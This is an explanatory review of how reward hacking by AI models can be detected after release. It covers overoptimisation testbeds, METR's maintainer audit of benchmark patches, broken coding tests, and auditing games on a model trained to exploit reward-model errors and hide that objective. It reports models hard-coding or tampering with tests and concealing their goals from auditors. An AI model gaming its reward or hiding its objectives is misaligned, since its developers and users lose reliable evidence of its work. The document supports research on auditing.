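# Judging after release whether an AI model gamed its reward: audits, complaints and delayed outcomes

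## Rewards, proxies and the evidence that arrives after release

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an AI model scores highly on the measure used to train it without doing what its developers wanted that measure to track. Developers can sometimes catch this during training, but it is harder to catch once the model is in use, because nobody then has a perfect record of which high scores came from good work.

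Reward gaming starts with the way developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a procedure scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the proxy reward, and it only approximates the true objective, which is what the people who set the task wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists everyday cases in which user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests for working code.

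Where the number comes from depends on the task. For code and mathematics a program can run the tests or compare the answer with a key. No such program exists for a letter or a summary, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, and developers therefore fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score $r$. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

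$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. A newer method replaces the trained reward model with an LLM judge, a language model that grades each response against a written rubric.

A small coding task shows how a proxy can diverge from the objective. Suppose a model must write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and its reward is the share of four tests the function passes, on the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The model can write out the calendar rule. It can also write `return year in (2000, 2024)`, which passes all four tests and earns the same reward but gives the wrong answer for 2028. If the model produces this shortcut more often than the rule, training strengthens the shortcut,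 and the model learns to game its reward. A model that has learned only part of the rule and writes `return year % 4 == 0` makes an ordinary error. Its function fails on 1900 and loses reward, so training discourages it. To a user, the shortcut's wrong answer for 2028 and this function's wrong answer for 2100 look like the same kind of failure.

Real cases resemble the toy one. Rogero describes coding agents that hard-code solutions to the tests or tamper with the tests. Rogero also reprints reasoning from OpenAI models during training, in which a model proposes making a verification function always return true.

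### One reward model plays the truth

In an experiment, researchers can supply the missing measure by choosing one and treating it as the truth. They call it the gold reward, and an experiment that pairs it with a proxy reward is a testbed. The classic testbed for language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which OpenAI researchers studied how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse.

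Human raters would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller models, called proxies, and scored the results with the large one, called the gold reward model.

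They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling the language model stays as it is, writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both, the gold score first rose with the proxy, then peaked and fell while the proxy went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

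$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model scores 0, and $d$ is the distance that optimisation has moved the model's behaviour. This distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model's distribution over responses and the starting model's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-$n$ it depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9, or $d \approx 2.4$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method, with $\alpha$ setting the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ setting how quickly that gain shrinks with distance.

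The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxy reward models had smaller $\beta$, so a developer could optimize further against them before the gain peaked. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

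The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also held when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score, as opposed to a mere levelling off, to optimisation pushing responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. By contrast, if the proxy equalled the gold reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, each point gained on the proxy would still add $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of a point of gold on average, so gold would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall.

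The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different, so one output inspected after release may not reflect the average trend. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 of the language model's answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top choice was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

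Others have since found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the pattern with rubrics: in a medical run the gold score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked what more preference data buys. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

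$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40%, and a developer who lets $K$ run well ahead of $\log M$ risks optimising for the proxy's mistakes.

All these reward-model experiments use a stand-in for the truth. Gao and colleagues consider this their main limitation. A real rater's label can miss what the person wanted, for instance when a response only looks right, and a testbed whose labels are true by construction cannot measure that error. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports a proxy rating rising while a gold rating falls, but does not treat the fall as a loss of quality as judged by people.

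### Sudden changes and planted flaws

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments, including road traffic and control of a patient's blood glucose, with nine proxy rewards that each differed somewhat from the true one. They then made the agents more capable, with larger networks, longer training, finer control or clearer observations. Five of the nine proxies produced misaligned behaviour. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed some level, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues bend smoothly.

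In the traffic example, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. This keeps the many cars on the highway from slowing down, so average speed rises, but the stopped car never finishes its commute. In most cases the proxy and the true reward still correlated positively, so a developer who checked only for that correlation would have had little warning.

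A testbed can also plant the flaw on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for training against LLM judges. Real judges have many overlapping biases, and the true quality of an essay or a piece of medical advice is usually unobservable, so a rising score is hard to interpret. CHERRL uses two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and its score serves as the clean reward. The other looks only for one planted feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The proxy reward is the clean score plus a bonus for the feature:

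$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b_{\text{target}}$$

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with one planted feature per run. The feature is particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise in the response, or a set output format. The weight $\alpha$, unrelated to the coefficient in the formulas of Gao and colleagues, is 0.5 in the main runs. They date the start of gaming to the step at which two signals have both passed a threshold: the average gap between proxy and clean reward, and the share of high-scoring responses that show the feature. They can then test whether an auditor who sees only the training logs finds that step. The clean reward is still a language model's opinion, and they rightly describe it as an operational reference for quality.

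### Four predictions

Testbeds suggest four things about released models that later evidence might confirm or contradict.

- *Divergence*: as training goes on, the proxy reward rises while the true objective stalls or falls.
- *Threshold*: the turn to gaming can come suddenly, at some level of capability or amount of training.
- *Frequency*: the gaming behaviours that occur in the testbed, and their rates, carry over to real use.
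- *Detector transfer*: a check that catches gaming in the testbed also catches it after release.

Divergence between the proxy and the true objective has the most support, including from ordinary training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a search agent, describes a reward that gave separate points for searching, citations and format. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. But an imperfect proxy does not always diverge in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives the wrong values but ranks outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour behaviour that training can reach.

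The evidence for the threshold prediction is weaker. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both. *SpecBench* (2026) reports the reverse of the pattern in Pan and colleagues. Coding agents of all abilities scored near the maximum on the visible tests, and the stronger models' scores fell less on hidden ones. Rogero surveyed such results and calls them mixed. Forecasts for a particular training run are more promising. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few reference runs to predict the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks, with a median error of 11.3%. However, people outside the developer seldom see the training stage that this forecast covers.

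Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on what the experimenters put in the testbed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants honeypots, deliberate loopholes that record their own use, in 89 coding environments, so that nobody has to judge afterwards whether an agent cheated. The resulting rate measures how often agents exploit a loophole when one is present. The rate in real use also depends on how often real tasks contain loopholes.

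Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors on their misaligned agents, and the results varied by task. Even within a single set of simulations, the detectors sometimes failed to transfer from one task to another.

### What arrives later, and what to ask of it

After release, evidence comes from four sources. In an expert audit, specialists check a sample of the model's outputs. Users send complaints without being asked. A held-out evaluation uses people or tests that played no part in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists held-out human judgement among the checks a model still needs after it has scored well on its reward model. Delayed outcomes are real-world results that become known days to years after the output, such as a patient recovering or a maintainer reverting a code change.

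Four questions apply to each of them.

Evidence that arrives after release can be noisy. Two competent auditors may disagree about the same output, and a patient may recover despite bad advice. More data reduces this noise.

Evidence gathered after release can be biased, and collecting more of it does not reduce the bias. Users complain about the failures they notice, and successful gaming is often hard to notice. New raters may accept the same polished wrong answers as the raters whose judgements trained the model. Such correlated errors make agreement between the two groups weaker evidence than it appears.

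Evidence that arrives after the developer has replaced the model can still be used to test a prediction, but it comes too late to protect that model's users.

Evidence gathered after release may cover only part of a model's use. An audit of coding sessions provides no evidence about medical advice, and outcome data exist only where somebody records them.

Noise and bias in a check that sorts outputs into gamed and clean come down to two rates, and their effect depends on a third. Take an imaginary audit of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them gamed:

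| | Gamed | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the output | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Check clears the output | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are gamed, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of gamed outputs that the check catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of clean outputs that the check clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%.

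A check that catches 80% of gamed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones may sound good, but if only 20 of 1,000 outputs are gamed, just 16 of its 65 flags are right, about a quarter. Reporting the flag rate as the rate of gaming would give 6.5%, more than three times the true 2%. In a testbed where half of 1,000 outputs are gamed, the same check flags 400 gamed outputs and 25 clean ones, so 94% of its flags are right. Gaming is common in many testbeds because their designers need to see it, and this alone can make a detector look more reliable than it would be where gaming is rare.

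The hard part is deciding which column each output belongs in. In a testbed, the gold reward determines this. After release, someone has to judge which outputs were gamed and which were ordinary errors, and any mistakes in those judgments affect the sensitivity figure. The four gamed outputs that the check cleared will go unnoticed unless someone also examines a sample of the 935 cleared outputs, and that sample has to be large when gaming is rare.

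## Maintainers review code that had passed its tests

Coding allows a direct comparison between a measurable score and expert judgement. Automated tests can check a change that an AI agent has made to a piece of software, and the software's maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project, can review the same change. In March 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an expert audit of this kind. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

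The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that a contributor once fixed through a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the project's main code. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch. A grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, and the rest check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

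### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, had already collected attempts at these tasks by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR removed stray debugging files from the models' patches and uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub, where these maintainers normally review code.

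The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 that had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches but not which ones, and it acknowledges that they may have guessed from the style. Because several models had attempted each issue, METR sent the patches out in waves, with no issue appearing twice in a wave. It found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again.

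The review differed from ordinary practice in two ways. The old code no longer worked with the projects' automated checks, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been prompted to write proper ones. This second change favours the agents.

Most patches that failed the automated tests never reached a maintainer. METR counted them all as rejections so that the test score and the maintainers' score would both cover all attempts. It had some reason to think this harmless. Software engineers working with OpenAI had screened the benchmark in 2024 for tests that would reject valid fixes. Maintainers also reviewed 31 of the failing patches, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. But METR had not picked the 31 patches at random, and one case in 27 is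 weak evidence for a rule that decides the outcome of about four attempts in ten.

### Dividing by the human baseline

METR measured how inconsistent reviewers are by putting a random half of the original human fixes (47) through the same review. Maintainers had already merged all of these into the real project, so a perfectly consistent reviewer with unchanged standards would accept every one. The four maintainers accepted about 68%. They seldom thought the rest were bad work. On average they rated the human fixes about 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or more. Much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

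METR therefore reports each score as a percentage of what human fixes achieve. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Every human fix passes the tests, so dividing the test score by its own baseline of 100% leaves it unchanged. With $T$ for the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests and $M$ for the share that maintainers accept,

$$\text{adjusted gap} = \frac{T}{1.00} - \frac{M}{0.68}$$

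Averaged over the five models, this gap is 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the division it is 34.9 points. The two published gaps are enough to work back to the approximate averages behind them:

| | Tests | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written patches accepted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Human fixes accepted | 100% | 68% | |
| AI rate as a share of the human rate | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

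Out of 100 attempts, about 58 pass the tests and maintainers approve 23. The adjustment adds ten or eleven approvals, on the assumption that an inconsistent reviewer rejected those patches. About four in ten of the passing patches are still unacceptable, a share METR describes in its summary as roughly half.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that reviewers reject good AI-written patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The human fixes show only how often reviewers accept good work. METR did not include patches known to be bad, so nobody knows how many of those the maintainers would have accepted. If they accepted some bad patches, the true gap is wider than 24 points. The gap could also be overstated, because maintainers may have recognised fixes that were already in their own project and approved them for that reason, which would make the human baseline too high.

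The baseline also rests on only 47 changes, and METR's error bars leave out that uncertainty. Still, the gap would close only if the maintainers' real acceptance rate for human fixes were about 39%, far below the 68% baseline. The results were much the same under a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as good if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

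METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. METR trusts the direction of this result more than the exact figures, because the benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of lengths and the estimates extrapolate beyond it.

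### Is the gap widening?

Across successive models, the maintainers' adjusted score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). METR calls this finding only suggestive. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn alone the difference reversed.

Even a firm difference of this size would not mean that newer models' passing patches were getting worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 15 months later, passed on 63, a rise of about 35 points. If maintainers had accepted the same adjusted share of passing patches from both models, about 58%, the score based on their decisions would have risen by only 20 points. That score would have grown roughly 12 points a year more slowly than the test score, with no change in the quality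 of a typical passing patch.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fitted several lines to METR's merge rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the others. A flat line had the lowest squared error, 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a gently rising one. If the post's conclusion were right, it would resemble the divergence prediction, in which the true objective stalls while the proxy reward climbs. But the data cover only five models, and with so few points a flat line has an advantage in this kind of test because it has fewer parameters to estimate, which leaves less room for error.

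METR found little improvement in the merge rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the reasons maintainers gave suggest that the code still changed. Many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on code quality.

### The reasons for rejection

Rejected patches were sorted by their main reason for rejection, though a few had no recorded category. *Core functionality* meant that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, *breaks other code* meant that it damaged something unrelated, and *code quality* covered verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. METR treats core functionality as the most serious category and code quality as the least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also drew more complaints about core functionality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was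 substantially weaker there than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers can object to the quality of code that behaves correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task from another project in which the agent had to write one helper function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result on screen is the same today, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, only the first line of each long warning will move. No test of present behaviour would catch this, and the maintainer who wrote the task treats it as grounds for rejecting the code.

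Such objections may reflect more than taste. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how well agents build on earlier changes written by agents and by people. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, the second change failed more often when an agent had written the first, though the effect varied by model and type of task. Standard measures of maintainability did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign in the code was subtle drift in behaviour, which suggests that the problems reviewers classify as poor quality can include small functional faults.

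None of METR's categories records reward gaming, and maintainers could hardly have used one, because they saw the finished patches without the transcripts that might show an agent looking for a way around the problem. They would classify both of the faulty leap-year functions described earlier as failures of core functionality, even though one was written to fit the tests and the other was based on half the calendar rule.

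Whether a bad patch counts as gaming also depends on what the reward was, and nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows whether it included tests like SWE-bench's for these five models. If it did, a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug could be a habit learned in training; otherwise, it may just be a mistake that a weak test missed.

Weak tests are common in this benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites the SWE-ABS project, which wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that they rejected about 20% of the patches the original tests had accepted, across 30 leading submissions. The agents in METR's study also had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from a maintainer and try again. METR thinks it likely that better prompting could fix many of the faults. Weak tests, the lack of feedback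 and poor prompting could each produce part of the 24 points without gaming. Separating these causes from gaming would take different evidence, such as the same maintainers' verdicts on one model before and after its developer trained it against tests.

### Tests that reject working code

METR's rule counts any patch that fails the tests as rejected, but OpenAI had published evidence two weeks earlier that correct patches can fail. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found material faults in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem under any other name fails.

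OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be more common, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, without counting any faulty tests among the rest. Aggarwal and Hu checked the whole benchmark with two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged if both thought that a competent developer's correct fix could fail. Earlier human audits and agent results had already settled the status of some tasks, and among these the judges flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 23% of tasks.

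Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 leading submissions. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some probably passed because the tests had become too lax, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers made the model loosen tests on unflagged tasks.

Counting all the regraded passes as correct would raise a submission's score by as much as 12 points. Those submissions did not come from METR's five agents, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. If METR's agents lost 12 points in the same way, and maintainers accepted those patches at the same 68% rate as human fixes, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. METR's own correction, based on the single case in 27 issues, barely changed the result and was probably too small.

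In February, when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with 731 in its public set. Leading models' pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, then investigated each flagged task inside the project's code, running tests and examining common failures, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.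 OpenAI summarises the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

There were four kinds of fault: tests that require unstated implementation details, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, misleading prompts, and tests that check too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue project, where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

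Tests that check too little let bad code pass, and the audit's two routes disagreed about this fault more than about anything else. Engineers labelled it the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted route did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be low. The filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, so it could miss tests that are too easy, which tend to produce passes. The engineers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, so any faults among the other 445 were not counted.

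OpenAI sells coding models that this benchmark ranked, and one of them did badly. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. But independent work supports the audit. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks for strict tests alone. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since replaced the benchmark and is billed as cleaner and harder to game.

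An agent that passes a faulty test by supplying a detail nobody mentioned may have seen the original fix during training. A benchmark's total can be roughly right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, because bad code that passes partly offsets good code that fails. An audit that looks only at passing outputs will miss the good code that failed.

### Newer models

METR lists several limits besides the single attempt. It studied one benchmark and one way of running the agents, the issues were old, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. Standards in open-source projects may also shift as more AI-written code arrives. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, does not think the result shows agents are useless. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*,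 he argues that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly.

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with later models. The closest thing is FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks that the AI company Cognition released in June 2026. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. They listed in advance the faults that would make them reject a patch, and a patch with any of those faults scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model at launch, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

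These figures do not update METR's. The maintainers wrote the criteria, but tests, scripts and an LLM judge apply them, so no maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and it reports no acceptance rate for ordinary human changes to serve as a baseline, as METR's 68% does. It claims an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro in grading errors, but applies that figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* tracks a revised version of the June release, while Cognition's leaderboard has already switched to version 2.0, which Epoch lists separately.

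## Auditors tested on models with a planted flaw

METR could not tell from its review how many bad patches the maintainers had accepted, and audits of released models likewise cannot show how many faults they missed. Researchers can measure how often an audit misses a fault by planting one in a model and giving the model to auditors who do not know what the fault is. The share of attempts that find it is the audit's sensitivity, here measured for whole models instead of single outputs.

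### A model trained to please reward models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted a version of Claude that sought high scores from reward models even when the scores were wrong, so they invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples, a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong and a preference for camelCase variable names in Python, where snake_case is the usual style.

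Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training. The original researchers first trained the model on made-up documents that presented the 52 errors as established facts, so it knew about the errors before being rewarded for exploiting them. They then trained it on example responses that exploited the errors, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward such responses.

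Reinforcement learning also taught the model not to reveal its objective. One of the 52 errors is that reward models give extremely low scores to any response admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. Hiding the objective therefore exploited an error in the imagined reward model, as adding chocolate did.

Marks and colleagues kept five of the errors out of the later training. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model exploited those five anyway, along with new errors that it learned of only from the prompt. This suggests it had picked up a general tendency to seek the reward model's approval, not just a set of separate habits.

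### Three of four teams found the objective

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model's suspicious behaviour without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does. The first three teams found the objective, but the fourth did not. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits took a few days.

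The most direct way for auditors to find the flaw was to search the training data by keyword or by meaning. A team that noticed odd mentions of chocolate, for example, could search for chocolate and find a document explaining the supposed error. Some auditors could also use sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable ideas. Only two teams had these tools, and one team succeeded without them.

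Auditors could also make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught it to keep the secret when it answered as the assistant, but it gave the secret away in 1.2% of the samples it wrote as the user. When it continued a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the errors.

Three successes out of three is a small sample. If each team had an even chance, all three would still succeed one time in eight. All three had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the success largely to the data.

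Anthropic later got better evidence by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which, unlike people, can repeat the game without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Searching the data by meaning and inspecting the model's internals were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may overstate the agent's ability.

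Pooling helps less than expected. Ten independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time. If that many runs were pooled, the pooling step probably missed some correct findings.

Access to training data should help with released models too, though perhaps less. The planted documents describe the errors, so a good search finds a written explanation of the flaw. An ordinary model's data might contain only a large set of ratings that lean slightly towards some feature, and the auditor would have to notice this without a description. Outside auditors usually have no access to the training data, as was true of the team that failed.

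### The public replication

In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy of the flawed model that anyone can test. They built it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, and trained it on the same made-up documents. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt they sampled several responses, counted how many of the errors each one exploited, and paired the two with the highest counts with the two with the lowest. The copy also learned to exploit the five errors they had left out of this stage.

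They then had Claude write conversations designed to extract a confession, and trained the copy to prefer replies that concealed the objective. The conversations often succeeded before this training. Afterwards, the copy almost never confessed in 100 new attempts, even when the questioner already knew the errors.

The user-role and third-person methods also produced no disclosures on the copy in 100 samples each. For the user-role method this could be chance, since 100 samples at its original rate of 1.2% would contain no disclosures about 30% of the time. The third-person method's original rate was 11.4%, at which this would happen only a few times in a million, so that method was weaker on the copy. A method that exposes one model's secret may therefore fail on another model with nearly the same fault.

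A standard sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result. One of its features became active where the copy exploited an error, both when it recommended films and when it added needless decimal places. The same feature responded to the made-up documents. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment in which auditors looked for models that underperform on purpose, warns that a method's success after the answer is known is weak evidence that it would have worked without that knowledge.

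Other researchers have since asked the copy about itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, then asked the copy 100 general questions. The answers revealed 16 of the 52 planted behaviours (31%), but never the objective behind them. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the copy 22 yes/no questions about matters such as hidden objectives and reward hacking, and concluded that its answers were too unreliable for real audits.

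### How much an audit misses

Testing auditors on a single planted objective gives a poor estimate of how often they find flaws in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator audit each model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied passages for the target model to continue.

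The result depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Gains were much smaller on models that had learned it from example conversations, which is probably closer to how a model learns a habit from rewards.

Success also depended on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds many probing conversations, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A tool's average sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of faults, which nobody knows for a released model.

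In Anthropic's work on auditing agents, one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to a reader's comment on the post, hard-coding test cases was among those it missed. If that is right, the agent missed the behaviour closest to the gaming that coding rewards encourage.

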